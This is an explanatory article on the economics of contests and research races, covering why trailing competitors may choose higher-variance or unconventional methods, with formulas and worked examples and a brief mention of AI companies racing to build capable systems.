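# Whether competitors who fall behind take bigger risks, in research races, tournaments and AI development

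## Why would a competitor who is behind want a riskier method?

Economists call any competition a contest if a participant's reward depends on doing better than rivals. Elections, promotions, football matches and patent races are all contests. Economists who model contests have long expected participants who are behind to switch to a method whose results vary more, even if it is somewhat worse on average, and those who are ahead to stay with a method whose results are predictable. Researchers have since looked for this behaviour among fund managers, athletes, experimental subjects and research firms. The question also applies to artificial intelligence, where several companies are competing to build the most capable systems and some are behind.

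The leader is the contestant who is ahead at a given moment, the laggard is the one who is behind, and the gap is the difference in their progress.

### Contests, tournaments and races

*Economic Contests* (O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 1984) gives everyday examples of contests in which a good performance earns little if somebody else's is better. Teachers grade on a curve, an aircraft manufacturer wins an order by submitting the most attractive proposal, and the food company Pillsbury runs a competition for recipes that use its products.

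A tournament ends at a set time and awards prizes by rank, while a race ends when someone reaches a goal. Research can take either form. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models a research tournament in which a sponsor fixes a prize in advance and gives it to whoever finds the most valuable innovation. In a patent race, the prize goes to the first firm with the invention, and the other firms' unfinished work earns nothing, however good it is.

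The standard model of a tournament comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Two workers compete, and each worker's output is an average level, which the worker can raise by investing in skill, plus luck. The firm announces two prizes beforehand and pays the larger to whichever worker produces more. The size of the winning margin doesn't affect pay. Lazear and Rosen used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. They explained the president's salary as a prize meant to make the people below compete for it.

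The workers in this model choose only their average output. Lazear and Rosen noted in a footnote that a worker can't control how widely luck varies. They also made the two workers identical, so each wins half the time in equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no contestant gains by changing only its own). Because neither worker is ahead or able to choose a riskier method, the model can't show what a worker who is behind would do.

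Comparing the risk of two methods requires knowing more than their average results. The variance of a method measures how widely its possible results spread around the average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the results. When results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. Economists call a change that widens the spread without changing the average a mean-preserving spread. Of two methods open to a contestant, the risky method is the one that would give that contestant the wider spread of results, and the safe method is the other.

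Competitors often have to choose between a safer method and a riskier one. *Less Risk, More Effort*, by Jacober and Santos-Pinto, gives the examples of a researcher choosing between a mainstream and a multidisciplinary project, and a Formula 1 team choosing between a conservative and an adventurous car before the season starts.

### A near miss pays the same as a rout

When only first place wins a prize, losing narrowly is as bad as losing by a lot. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) explore the consequences with a simple model in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*. It has four possible results, which we can number from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Playing safe guarantees a weak contestant a 2 and a strong contestant a 3. The risky method gives either of them a 4 if it works and a 1 if it fails, and it works more often for the strong contestant.

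Suppose a weak contestant faces a strong one who plays safe and scores 3. The weak contestant's safe method always scores 2, so it always loses. The risky method scores 4 one time in five and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.6, which is worse than the safe method's 2, but it wins the prize 20% of the time. When it fails, scoring 1 instead of 2 makes no difference, because both scores lose.

The argument depends on how the prize is awarded. Under a piece rate, which pays for each unit of output, the drop from 2 to 1 would reduce the weak contestant's pay, so playing safe would be better. Playing safe would also be better in any contest where a very bad result brings its own penalty, such as bankruptcy or dismissal.

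### The chance of winning in a single round

Real results rarely take only four values, and a laggard usually has some chance of winning even with the safe method, so the general case needs a formula. Let d be the gap between the two contestants' average results, sL the standard deviation of the laggard's result, and sF the standard deviation of the leader's (F for front). Assume that both results follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and that they are independent, meaning that knowing one contestant's result doesn't help predict the other's.

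Now subtract the leader's result from the laggard's. The difference also follows a normal distribution. Its average is −d. Its variance is sL² + sF², because the variances of independent quantities add up even when one subtracts the quantities themselves. The laggard wins if the difference comes out above zero, and the probability of that is

Φ( −d / √(sL² + sF²) )

where Φ(x) stands for the share of a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x.

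As long as there is a gap, the number inside the brackets is negative. A larger standard deviation for either contestant increases the denominator and moves the number towards zero, which raises the laggard's chance of winning towards Φ(0), or one half. The leader's chance falls by the same amount. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, proved this for two contestants of unequal ability. Their contestants also decide how hard to work, but in equilibrium both work equally hard, so effort cancels out and each contestant's chance depends only on the gap and the total variance. If the contestants are level, d is zero and each wins half the time, whatever the standard deviations.

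A trailing competitor gains as much from an increase in the variance of the leader's performance as from an equal increase in its own, but it can usually change only its own.

Suppose the leader averages 60 points and the laggard 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √50, or about 7.1, so the laggard wins about 8% of the time. If the laggard switches to a riskier method that also averages 50 but has a standard deviation of 15, the standard deviation of the difference rises to about 15.8, and the laggard's chance of winning more than triples, to about 26%.

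The risky method can be attractive even when it is worse on average. If it lowers the laggard's average by 5 points, to 45, the gap grows to 15, but the laggard still wins about 17% of the time, twice as often as with the safe method. The risky method remains the better choice until it lowers the average by about 12 points. The gap is then 22 points instead of 10, but the spread of the difference between the two competitors' results has grown in the same proportion, so the laggard's chance of winning is the same as with the safe method.

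In the table, the laggard is always 10 points behind and the leader's standard deviation is always 5, but the laggard's method varies. The last column shows how far that method's average result could fall before the laggard would be better off with the safe method.

| Laggard's standard deviation | Chance of winning at the same average | Largest acceptable drop in average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (safe method) | 8% | none |
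| 10 | 19% | 6 points |
| 15 | 26% | 12 points |
| 30 | 37% | 33 points |
| 50 | 42% | 61 points |

The formula also implies that the largest drop in average that a laggard would accept for a given increase in spread is proportional to the gap. With the standard deviations of 5 and 15 used above, that drop is about 1.24 times the gap, so a laggard who is 2 points behind would give up only about 2.5 points of average, and one who is 20 points behind would give up nearly 25. A contestant who is barely behind therefore has little reason to gamble. One who is 20 points behind has almost nothing to lose, because the safe method wins only about once in 400 attempts, while the risky method wins about once in ten.

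However wide the spread of its results, a laggard in a two-way contest can't raise its chance of winning above one half if its average is equal to or lower than its rival's. Hvide and Kristiansen found a related problem when they let contestants with normally distributed results choose any variance freely. The weaker ones chose ever larger variances until each of n contestants had a 1 in n chance of winning, so the contest became a lottery that no longer picked out the able. They called this result unsatisfactory and turned to the four-value model, which limits how risky a method can be. Real laggards are similarly limited to the methods that exist, and the formula doesn't show how wide a spread those methods offer or how much they lower the average.

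The leader has the opposite incentive, because extra spread lowers its chance of winning. In the example, it wins about 92% of the time with the safe method. If it switched to a method with a standard deviation of 15 while the laggard stayed at 5, it would win only about 74% of the time. A leader who had started with the riskier method would give up as much as 5.5 points of its average to remove the extra spread. But if the laggard has already raised its own standard deviation to 15, caution helps the leader little. Even removing all uncertainty from its own result would raise the leader's chance of winning only from about 74% to about 75%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the laggard's result.

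The laggard's preference for risk comes from the form of payment, as a comparison with the piece rate shows. If the winner gets $100,000 and the loser $40,000, the safe method earns the laggard about $44,700 on average, and the risky method, which lowers the average score by 5 points, earns about $50,300. At a piece rate of $1,000 a point, the same person would average $50,000 with the safe method and $45,000 with the risky one. A person who cares only about average income would therefore choose the risky method in the tournament and the safe one under the piece rate.

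The formula describes one round between two contestants with independent luck, and its result can change if any of those conditions fails. In a race with many stages, a laggard may have later chances to catch up, which changes the value of gambling now. When two contestants use the same method, their results tend to rise and fall together, so a laggard may prefer a different method simply because it is different. Kräkel and Sliwka also found cases in which the laggard plays safe or the leader gambles, because the choice of method can change how much effort is worthwhile for both sides.

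### Where the idea came from

Jacober and Santos-Pinto credit the economist Stephen Bronars with the first analysis of a tournament in which contestants choose their level of risk. In his model, the contest unfolds over time. A trailing player tends to choose a high-risk strategy to catch up, while the leader chooses a low-risk one to protect the advantage. Bronars made this prediction in a working paper, *Strategic Behavior in Tournaments*, before proofs of it were published. Kräkel and Sliwka date the paper to 1986, while Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, list it as an unpublished paper from 1987.

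Sherwin Rosen, who helped develop the 1981 tournament model, referred to the idea in a 1988 article on promotions and elections. Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, then tested it with data from farmers who raise broiler chickens under contract and whose pay depends on how they perform relative to other growers. They found evidence consistent with the prediction that, in a tournament among growers of unequal ability, the abler ones choose less risky strategies. The finding is suggestive, but abler farmers may also have steadier results simply because their skill prevents accidents, not because they are trying to protect a lead.

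The chicken farmers also differ from Bronars's players in that the laggards among them are weaker from the start, rather than falling behind during the contest. Kräkel and Sliwka pointed out that the mathematics is the same, because an advantage in ability and a head start both enter the formula as d. But evidence about one kind of laggard is harder to apply to the other. A researcher can compare the choices the same person makes when ahead at half-time one week and behind the next, whereas weak and strong competitors may differ in many things besides their position.

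Kräkel and Sliwka call this mechanism the likelihood effect, to distinguish risk's direct influence on the chance of winning from its influence on effort. In *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008) give the usual explanation that the weaker player "has nothing to lose" and that good luck may make up for lower ability. "Nothing to lose" is a slight overstatement, because a laggard can take too much risk. The laggard in the worked example has an 8% chance of winning, and a risky method that lowered its average by 20 points would cut that chance to about 3%.

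### Wide spread, high speed and danger to others

People call several different things "risky". A motor-racing team that is behind might bet on rain and fit wet-weather tyres while the track is dry. It might run the engine harder than the maker advises and hope it lasts. Or its driver might force the car into a gap that is too small and put another car into the wall. The formula above describes the bet on the tyres and applies only partly to the other two.

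The tyre bet widens the spread of the team's own result. Variance-seeking, in the strict sense, means choosing the wider spread for its own sake, even though it leaves the average result unchanged or makes it worse. A contestant who takes up a method with uncertain results may think it is better on average, and would then have chosen it without a rival. A choice shows variance-seeking only if it makes sense because of the contestant's position and would otherwise be a mistake.

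Running the engine harder is faster but may fail, so it changes the average finishing time as well as the spread, and the average can move in either direction. Suppose a firm needs 12 months to finish a product with its usual method, while its rival will finish in 9. One shortcut takes 6 months nine times out of ten and 24 months otherwise. It averages 7.8 months, so even a firm with no competitors would want it. Another shortcut takes 6 months only four times out of ten and 24 months otherwise. It averages 16.8 months, so a firm with no competitors should stick with its usual method. But the firm that is behind would certainly lose with that method, and the second shortcut gives it a 40% chance of winning. Both shortcuts look like haste from outside, but only the second is variance-seeking, because it is slower on average.

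Haste also has causes unrelated to being behind. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who must weigh the better quality they would get by letting a project mature against the danger that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so in the model scientists rush these projects the most and do them worst. The pressure comes from the number of rivals and affects a scientist who is slightly ahead as well as one who is slightly behind. Economists' examples sometimes confuse working faster with having more variable results. Hvide and Kristiansen illustrate a safe method with an employee who works thoroughly and a risky one with an employee who works hastily, though hasty work could easily be worse on average and no more variable.

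The driver who forces his way into the gap endangers someone else, but the formula includes only the contestants' results and the prize. Harm to other drivers, spectators or the public counts only if it comes back to the contestant as a penalty. The hazard of a method is the chance, per unit of time, that it causes a disaster that also harms people who did not cause it. This is separate from the spread of the contestant's results. A factory owner who saves money by leaving out a filter can create a high hazard with a narrow spread, because he knows almost exactly what he will save and the neighbours bear the consequences. A chemist who stakes three years on an eccentric idea can face a wide spread without creating any hazard, because the worst outcome is having nothing to publish.

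A trailing competitor's interest in a wide spread of results is therefore not by itself a reason to expect it to be careless with other people's safety. It might be careless if the dangerous method is also the uncertain one, or if taking the more dangerous route saves time, though saving time helps the leader too. An AI company that is behind and tries an untested way of training its systems mainly risks its own time and money. A company that skips safety tests to release a system a month sooner may know quite well what it will gain, and much of the danger falls on people outside the company.

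## What does a trailing firm do in a race with many stages?

In a single-round contest, a competitor chooses a method once and then finds out whether it has won. A research race can last for years, and each firm learns something about its rival's progress along the way. A trailing firm can gamble early or late, return to the safe method if the gamble pays off, or drop out. Economists first studied the decision to drop out, using models in which no firm could choose a riskier method.

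### When firms choose only how hard to work

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, two firms do research at the same fixed pace and decide only whether to continue. A firm's chance of making the discovery on any given day rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on research. At first that chance is so small that a day's research costs more than it can be expected to earn, so the investment pays off only later. One firm alone would expect to profit, but if both kept going until one made the discovery, both would expect to lose money.

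Under these assumptions, a firm that starts even one day early ends up with no competitor. The late starter might still make the discovery first by luck, but it can never catch up in experience, because both firms gain experience at the same rate. The early starter is therefore the first to have enough experience to expect a profit from continuing even against a rival. It won't quit after that, so the late starter, which still expects a loss, has to. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter drops out at once. Fudenberg and colleagues called this ε-preemption, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. It happens even if the late starter's chance of winning is almost as good as its rival's.

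A trailing firm has a reason to stay in the race only if it could become the favourite to win. In a two-stage race, for example, it may finish the first stage before the leader does, and the leader may then quit.

Slow news about a rival's progress can also keep a laggard in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race in which a firm can stand still, move one step, or move two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's latest move only after making its own. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, but a firm one step behind might draw level before the leader can respond. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the leader has one step to go and the laggard has two. Moving one step costs 5 and moving two costs 12. In equilibrium, the leader moves at double speed 76% of the time to deter the laggard, and the laggard drops out 86% of the time. If the laggard moves two steps,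 there is a 24% chance that the leader moved slowly, which produces a tie and an even chance of the patent. The laggard therefore has a 12% chance of winning overall, worth 12 on average, which only covers the cost of the move and leaves it with an expected gain of zero even though it is just one step behind.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect its behaviour only in the first stage. They added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In this version, the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

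People in a laboratory followed these predictions only loosely. A later working paper, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, reports a test of the 1987 model. Leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind, and the race did not come closer to a monopoly as the gap widened. The models may therefore overstate how readily a trailing competitor gives up.

Firms in these models choose how much research to do, but not how widely its results vary. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, an early model that lets firms choose both, has two stages of innovation. The leader again invests more, but the laggard is more likely to choose a riskier research path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

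### A contest with a fixed end date

*A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) studies a contest in which two players can change methods at any moment until time runs out. The state of play is a single number, which we can think of as player 1's lead, negative when player 1 is behind. The lead drifts at a constant average rate that neither player can alter, but it also fluctuates at random, and the players' choices determine the size of the fluctuations. Player 1 wants the lead to end above zero, and player 2 wants it to end below zero.

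The solution is simple if the players' luck is independent, so that their variances add up. Whoever is on course to lose uses the risky method, and the other player uses the safe one. If the lead passes to the other side, they swap. Since one player is always gambling and the other is always playing safe, the total variance stays constant, and player 1's chance of winning is

Φ( (x + m·t) / √((s² + R²)·t) )

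where x is the current lead, m is the drift, t is the time left, and s² and R² are the variances that the safe and risky methods add per unit of time. As before, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

The laggard in the one-round example is 10 points behind. If the standard deviations of 5 and 15 apply to the whole contest and there is no drift, its chance of winning is 26%. With the same time left, its chance would be 38% if it were only 5 points behind and 17% if it were 15 points behind. An even bet on 5 points is therefore worth taking, because winning it adds about 11 percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning the contest, while losing it takes away only about 9. The same bet is bad for the leader, which would lose more from a swing against it than it would gain from a swing in its favour.

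The 26% is the same as in a single round, so being able to change methods during the contest doesn't help the laggard. A laggard that takes the lead can protect it, but the player it overtook can then gamble to win it back.

In this contest, the trailing player's best choice is the same whether the deficit is small or large. Neither player has any reason to quit, because a player loses nothing by continuing.

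### Races without a last round

Companies rarely compete up to a fixed date. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, modelled a race with infinitely many periods, in which each firm chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance method of moving forward. No final period decides the result, so a firm has to weigh its prospects in all future periods. Cabral showed that, under certain conditions, the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles in equilibrium, and presented this as a formal version of the idea in sport that a team that is behind has nothing to lose. In separate work, Cabral let firms choose how closely their results would move with their rival's.

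In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (2007), Anderson and Cabral made the race continuous. In the working-paper version (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), the state summarizes how far ahead player 1 is. The firms' choices affect the variance of this gap but not its average movement. Each firm earns income continuously, and it earns more the further ahead it is, between a minimum and a maximum. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

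The reason becomes clear from an equation for the value of a firm's position. Let V be that value, y the firm's current income, r the interest rate at which it discounts future income, and s² the total variance of the gap per unit of time. If the gap has no tendency of its own to grow or shrink, then

r·V = y + ½·s²·V″

where V″ measures how the value curves as the gap changes. When V″ is positive, a step forward gains more than a step back loses, and the firm prefers more variance. According to the equation, this happens when r·V is greater than y. Since r·V is the steady income that would be worth as much as the firm's uncertain future, a firm wants to gamble when it expects its future to be better than its present.

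A firm that is far behind gambles because it already earns close to the minimum, so its income can hardly fall but might rise a lot. A firm far ahead plays safe, since its income can hardly rise and might fall.

Patience matters because an impatient firm cares mostly about how the next step would change its income. Suppose a laggard earns 2 million a year. One step forward would raise its income to 3 million, and a second would raise it to 12 million, but after one step back it would lose its last large customer and earn nothing. A bet with equal chances of moving one step forward or back would give it an average of 1.5 million next year, so an impatient firm would decline. A patient firm would also count the chance of reaching 12 million later, and might accept. A laggard short of cash may have to act like an impatient firm, even if its owners are patient.

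Anderson and Cabral also find that if two firms' combined income is lowest when they are level, both will gamble while neither is far ahead. Each level firm then expects to earn more on average in the future than it does now, so it wants more variance. Suppose that level competitors undercut each other's prices until each earns only 1 million, while a leader earns 10 million and a laggard nothing. Either level firm would accept an even chance of becoming the leader or the laggard, because the average is 5 million. Since both firms add variance to the gap, a dominant firm emerges quickly. If level firms earned 6 million each, both would play safe. If their combined income were the same at every gap, as when they divide a market of fixed size, the laggard would gain from more variance exactly where the leader would lose from it.

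### The Hail Mary pass

In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, desperate throw by a team about to lose. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which firms can use risky methods or drop out. Unlike Anderson and Cabral's model, it allows the risky method to be better or worse on average than the safe one.

Two firms in this model compete for a prize P. Each pays a cost c per unit of time while it stays in the race, and a firm that leaves can't return. At every moment, a firm still in the race chooses the safe method (a = 0) or the risky one (a = 1), and its progress k changes according to

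dk = (1 + a·π) dt + a·σ dw

The safe method moves the firm forward by exactly 1 unit per unit of time. The risky method moves it forward by 1 + π on average, where π may be negative, and adds random fluctuations dw, scaled by σ. The two firms' fluctuations are independent.

Only the leading firm can win, so a trailing firm must overtake it first. The leader has a constant chance λ per unit of time of finishing and taking the whole prize. Both firms discount the future at a rate r. They base their decisions only on the gap between them, because the absolute amount of progress doesn't affect either firm's prospects. The payoffs include only the prize and the costs, whereas models of AI races also include harm to outsiders.

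Liu found an equilibrium for every value of π. In all of them, the laggard drops out when the gap reaches a boundary, k\*, and uses the risky method at every smaller gap, no matter how bad that method is. If the laggard stayed in and played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never change. The laggard would then pay its costs until the leader won, so it does better to drop out unless it uses the risky method.

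The leader's behaviour depends on the average return of the risky method, and there are three cases:

| Average return of the risky method | Laggard, until it drops out | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Low: no better than the safe method (π ≤ 0) | gambles | plays safe |
| Medium: somewhat better | gambles | plays safe with a small lead, gambles when the laggard is close to dropping out |
| High: much better | gambles | gambles |

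The line between medium and high is at π/σ = ½·√(r + λ)·f(φ). The profitability of the race, φ = λP/c, is the leader's expected winnings per unit of time divided by its costs. φ must be greater than 1, or even the leader would leave. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as the race becomes more profitable.

A numerical example shows how large these quantities can be. Measure time in months and progress in months of work with the safe method. Let the leader need 25 months on average to finish (λ = 0.04), let r be 0.01 a month and σ be 1, and let the prize be worth 125 months of costs, so that φ is 5. The risky method then has a medium return if it is up to about 10% faster on average than the safe one. Solving the model for risky methods that are no better than the safe one gives these boundaries:

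| Average monthly progress with the risky method | Gap at which the laggard drops out |
|---|---|
| 1 month (same as the safe method) | 5.2 months |
| Half a month | 3.1 months |
| None | 2.2 months |
| One month backwards | 1.4 months |

The last row shows extreme variance-seeking. The laggard uses a method that loses, on average, a month's work every month, because its fluctuations give the laggard some chance of getting ahead, while the safe method gives it none. It does this only when it is less than about a month and a half behind.

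A larger prize keeps the laggard in the race when it is further behind, but the boundary at which it quits grows less than proportionally. If the risky method is as fast on average as the safe one, doubling the prize moves the boundary from 5.2 months behind to 7.3, and a second doubling moves it to 9.5. If σ shrinks to zero, the boundary does too, and the model becomes the older kind of race, in which the slightest lead drives the rival out.

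Increasing the leader's speed, λ, can raise or lower the boundary. A leader that needs a long time to finish makes being ahead less profitable, while one that is about to finish leaves the laggard no time to catch up. With the other numbers unchanged, the boundary is about 2 months if the leader needs 100 months on average, 5.2 months if it needs 25, and 3.4 months if it needs only one.

In the medium case, the leader has a different reason to use the risky method. If that method is 5% faster on average, a leader with a small lead still refuses it, because it could lose first place through a run of bad luck. The leader switches to the risky method when the laggard is within about 2.2 months of dropping out. The extra speed may make the laggard drop out, which would guarantee the leader's victory, and by then the lead is large enough to absorb some bad luck. Liu calls this the preemptive motive.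 The leader is attracted by the higher average, so this isn't variance-seeking in the strict sense. At every gap where the laggard is still competing, the leader would prefer the same average with less variance.

Liu proved that each equilibrium is the only one within a large family, but left open whether others exist outside it. The results also depend on the strong assumption that a laggard can't win without overtaking, which makes safe play worthless. Liu relaxed this assumption in an extension where the laggard may finish first at a lower rate and the loser may receive a smaller prize, and the three kinds of equilibrium still exist. A sponsor with a small budget keeps the laggard in the race longest by giving all the money to the winner, but one with a large enough budget can keep both firms from ever dropping out by dividing the money almost equally.

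### Two steps behind with two rounds left

A much smaller race shows the same choices without calculus. The laggard is two steps behind with two rounds left. The leader always uses the safe method, which moves it one step a round. The laggard can do the same or use a risky method, which has a 1 in 4 chance of moving it three steps and otherwise doesn't move it at all. The risky method is worse on average, at three quarters of a step a round.

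If the laggard plays safe twice, it finishes two steps behind and loses. If it gambles in the first round and succeeds, it moves three steps while the leader moves one, and they are level with one round left. The laggard should then play safe, because that produces a tie, which it wins half the time if a coin toss decides ties, whereas a second gamble would win only 1 time in 4. Overall, the laggard wins 1 time in 8 if it gambles once and then plays safe, compared with 1 in 16 if it gambles in both rounds.

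Playing safe first and gambling in the second round also wins 1 time in 8, so without costs the timing makes no difference. Costs favour gambling early, because the laggard can quit if the gamble fails. Suppose the prize is worth 80 and each round costs 5. A laggard that gambles first pays for the second round only if the gamble succeeds, so its expected profit is 3.75. If it waits until the second round to gamble, it has to pay for both rounds, and its expected profit is zero.

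The table shows the best choice at other gaps, with two rounds left and the same prize and costs.

| Steps behind | Chance of winning with the best play, ignoring costs | Expected profit from staying in | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 | play safe |
| 1 | 34% | 17.5 | gamble |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3.75 | gamble |
| 3 | 6% | −1.25 | drop out |
| 4 | 3% | −3.75 | drop out |

### Why a larger gap need not bring a larger gamble

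A trailing firm takes the risky method only when its deficit is within a certain range. In the small race, that range is one or two steps. In Liu's model, it begins as soon as the firm falls behind and ends at k\*. Beyond that range, the risky method is still the firm's best chance of winning, but the chance is too small to justify the cost.

In the single round of the previous section, the further behind a contestant was, the more of its average result it would give up for the same extra spread. That pattern can reverse in a long race, because a firm has to keep paying to stay in and can drop out, while a contestant in the single round has already entered and pays nothing more. In the numerical example of Liu's model, a firm two months behind will use a risky method that makes no progress on average. A firm four months behind would rather drop out than use that method, and will stay only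 if it has a risky method nearly as fast as the safe one. The worst gambles therefore come from firms that are close behind.

Where the band ends depends on the size of the prize, the cost of continuing and the quality of the available gambles, so the same gap can lead firms to gamble in one industry and exit in another. Costs may also work differently than in Liu's model. In Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* (2016), for instance, catching up by the usual route becomes more expensive as the gap grows, so laggards switch to an unconventional technology only once the gap is large.

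Tests of these models need data on the firms that leave as well as those that stay. A sample of only the remaining firms will contain few that are far behind, and those few may have stayed because they had unusually good gambles or low costs. A straight-line comparison of risk with distance could then find no relationship, even if every firm behaved as Liu's model predicts.

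## When does a trailing firm leave the leader's path?

The models so far treated the two competitors' luck as independent, but rivals who use the same method share some of their luck. If two drug companies target the same protein and it turns out to be unrelated to the disease, both fail, and the company that was behind is still behind. The trailing firm can overtake only if its result differs enough from the leader's. It may therefore prefer a method because the leader isn't using it, even if that method's results are no more variable.

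### Luck that both sides share

The correlation between two results, written r, measures how far they rise and fall together. It is 1 if they always move in step, 0 if they are independent, and negative if one tends to be good when the other is bad. The variance of the difference between the laggard's result and the leader's is

sL² + sF² − 2·r·sL·sF

The earlier single-round formula applies when the correlation r is 0. A positive correlation reduces the variance of the difference between the two sides' results, because luck that helps or hurts both equally cancels out. If r is 1 and both have the same standard deviation, that variance is zero, and the laggard always loses by exactly the gap.

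Suppose again that the leader averages 60 points and the laggard 50, but the leader's method now has a standard deviation of 15. If the laggard uses the same method and most of the luck is shared, so that r is 0.9, the laggard wins about 7% of the time. Switching to an unrelated method with the same average and spread would raise that to 32%. The switch would still help even if it lowered the laggard's average by 21 points.

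| Laggard's method (average 50 in every case) | Standard deviation | Correlation with the leader | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's method | 15 | 0.9 | 7% |
| The leader's method, pushed harder | 30 | 0.9 | 29% |
| An unrelated method | 15 | 0 | 32% |
| An unrelated method with steadier results | 5 | 0 | 26% |
| A method that tends to do well when the leader's does badly | 15 | −0.5 | 35% |

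Switching to an unrelated method helps this laggard more than using the leader's method with twice the spread. The laggard can gain even if its results become steadier. In the fourth row, its chance of winning nearly quadruples, but an observer who looked only at its own results would conclude that it had become more cautious.

### A choice between two research paths

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, models a race in which two firms climb a ladder of product quality and earn incomes that depend on how many steps separate them. Each has a fixed research budget, so its only decision in each period is which of two paths to spend it on. A firm moves up one step if its path works. If both firms take the same path, either both move up or neither does, while on different paths their results are independent. Cabral's example is two laboratories testing ceramics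 in search of a better superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance. Success depends on the ceramic, not on which laboratory tests it.

As in Anderson and Cabral's race, a leader far enough ahead has more to lose than to gain from a change in the gap, while the reverse is true for the laggard. The leader can preserve the gap by taking the same path as the laggard, so the laggard wants to be on the other path.

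When the paths are equally promising, the firms are in effect playing matching pennies. In that game, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so each firm takes each path half the time.

When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. Suppose the better path works 50% of the time and the other 40%, and that at the current gap the leader would lose twice as much from a step back as it would gain from a step forward. In equilibrium, the leader takes the better path 80% of the time and the laggard 20%. The gap narrows in 14% of periods and widens in 20%, so on average the laggard falls further behind. It accepts this because it gains twice as much when the gap narrows as it loses when the gap widens.

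The laggard gives up average progress only so that its results don't depend on the same luck as the leader's. A firm without a rival would be wrong to make the same choice. The choice isn't variance-seeking in the strict sense, because a path that works 40% of the time has slightly less variable results than one that works 50% of the time.

In the example, if the worse path worked less than one time in three, both firms would always take the better one and the gap would never change. Cabral's proof that the gap tends to widen covers only cases where the two paths are nearly equal in quality and the leader is far ahead, though it extends to smaller leads under further assumptions about income and patience. If the firms are impatient and each extra step of lead raises income by more than the last, the gap can tend to close instead. The result also requires the firms' outcomes to be equally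 correlated whichever path they share. If they were more correlated on the worse path, the leader might be the one that fell back.

In older theories, two firms' combined profits are highest when one of them dominates, so the leader invests more than the laggard and the gap between them widens. Cabral excluded that explanation by holding combined income and research spending constant. Data on spending alone would therefore miss the cause in Cabral's model, where the gap can widen even if the two firms have equal budgets.

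### When one of the methods is safe

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two contestants who choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. They let the results of the two contestants' risky strategies be correlated to any degree, and found that the choices depend heavily on that correlation and on the size of any lead.

A small example shows why correlation matters. One contestant leads by 10 points. The safe method adds nothing to a contestant's score, and the risky method adds a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15. The table gives the trailing contestant's chance of winning.

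| | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard plays safe | 0% | 25% |
| Laggard gambles, independent luck | 25% | 32% |
| Laggard gambles, correlation of 0.9 | 25% | 7% |

If the two firms' luck is independent, the laggard should gamble whatever the leader does, and the leader should play safe. If their luck has a correlation of 0.9, a leader facing a gambling laggard does better to gamble too, because copying cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 25% to 7%. But if the leader gambles, the laggard should play safe and hope that the leader's gamble goes badly. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable, as in Cabral's race. In equilibrium, each gambles about 58% of the time, and the laggard wins about 15% of the time.

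When the laggard gambles, a leader that gambles too reduces the variance of the difference between them if the correlation between their gambles is above one half, and increases it if the correlation is lower. At one half, the variance is the same whether one firm gambles or both do.

In this example, the size of the lead affects the chances of winning but not the point at which copying becomes worthwhile. It affects both if the risky method is also better on average. Suppose the method adds 2 points on average. If the contestants' luck is independent, a leader less than about 7 points ahead should use it for the extra points, and one further ahead should play safe. If their luck has a correlation of 0.25, the leader should use it up to a lead of about 11 points, because joining the laggard's gamble is then less dangerous.

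Nieken and Sliwka also ran a laboratory experiment, and subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted. A laboratory suits this question because the experimenter can set the correlation, which real companies and outside observers would have to guess. The result is therefore better evidence that people understand the incentive than that firms act on it.

### How a leader copies, and what stops it

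Sailors call this kind of copying "covering". In a race between two boats, the leading boat matches the other's turns, so that any change in the wind helps or hurts both. Jan-Michael Ross and Dmitry Sharapov studied the tactic using instrument data, recorded many times a second, on the yachts' movements in head-to-head races in the 2011–2012 America's Cup World Series. In an article for Imperial College London, they argue that copying can protect a lead when conditions are uncertain and the leader has no time to judge whether the rival's move is good. Their business example is Apple, which released a phone with a larger screen after Samsung did, although Steve Jobs had said that such phones would never sell.

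Covering fails if the leader's boat is much slower or, in business, if the leader can't carry out the move it wants to copy. In the Imperial College London article's example, a leader can quickly follow a rival into a new region only if it has distributors there. Copying is also a poor choice when absolute performance matters as well as rank, because a leader that follows a laggard onto a worse path keeps its place but ends up with a worse product.

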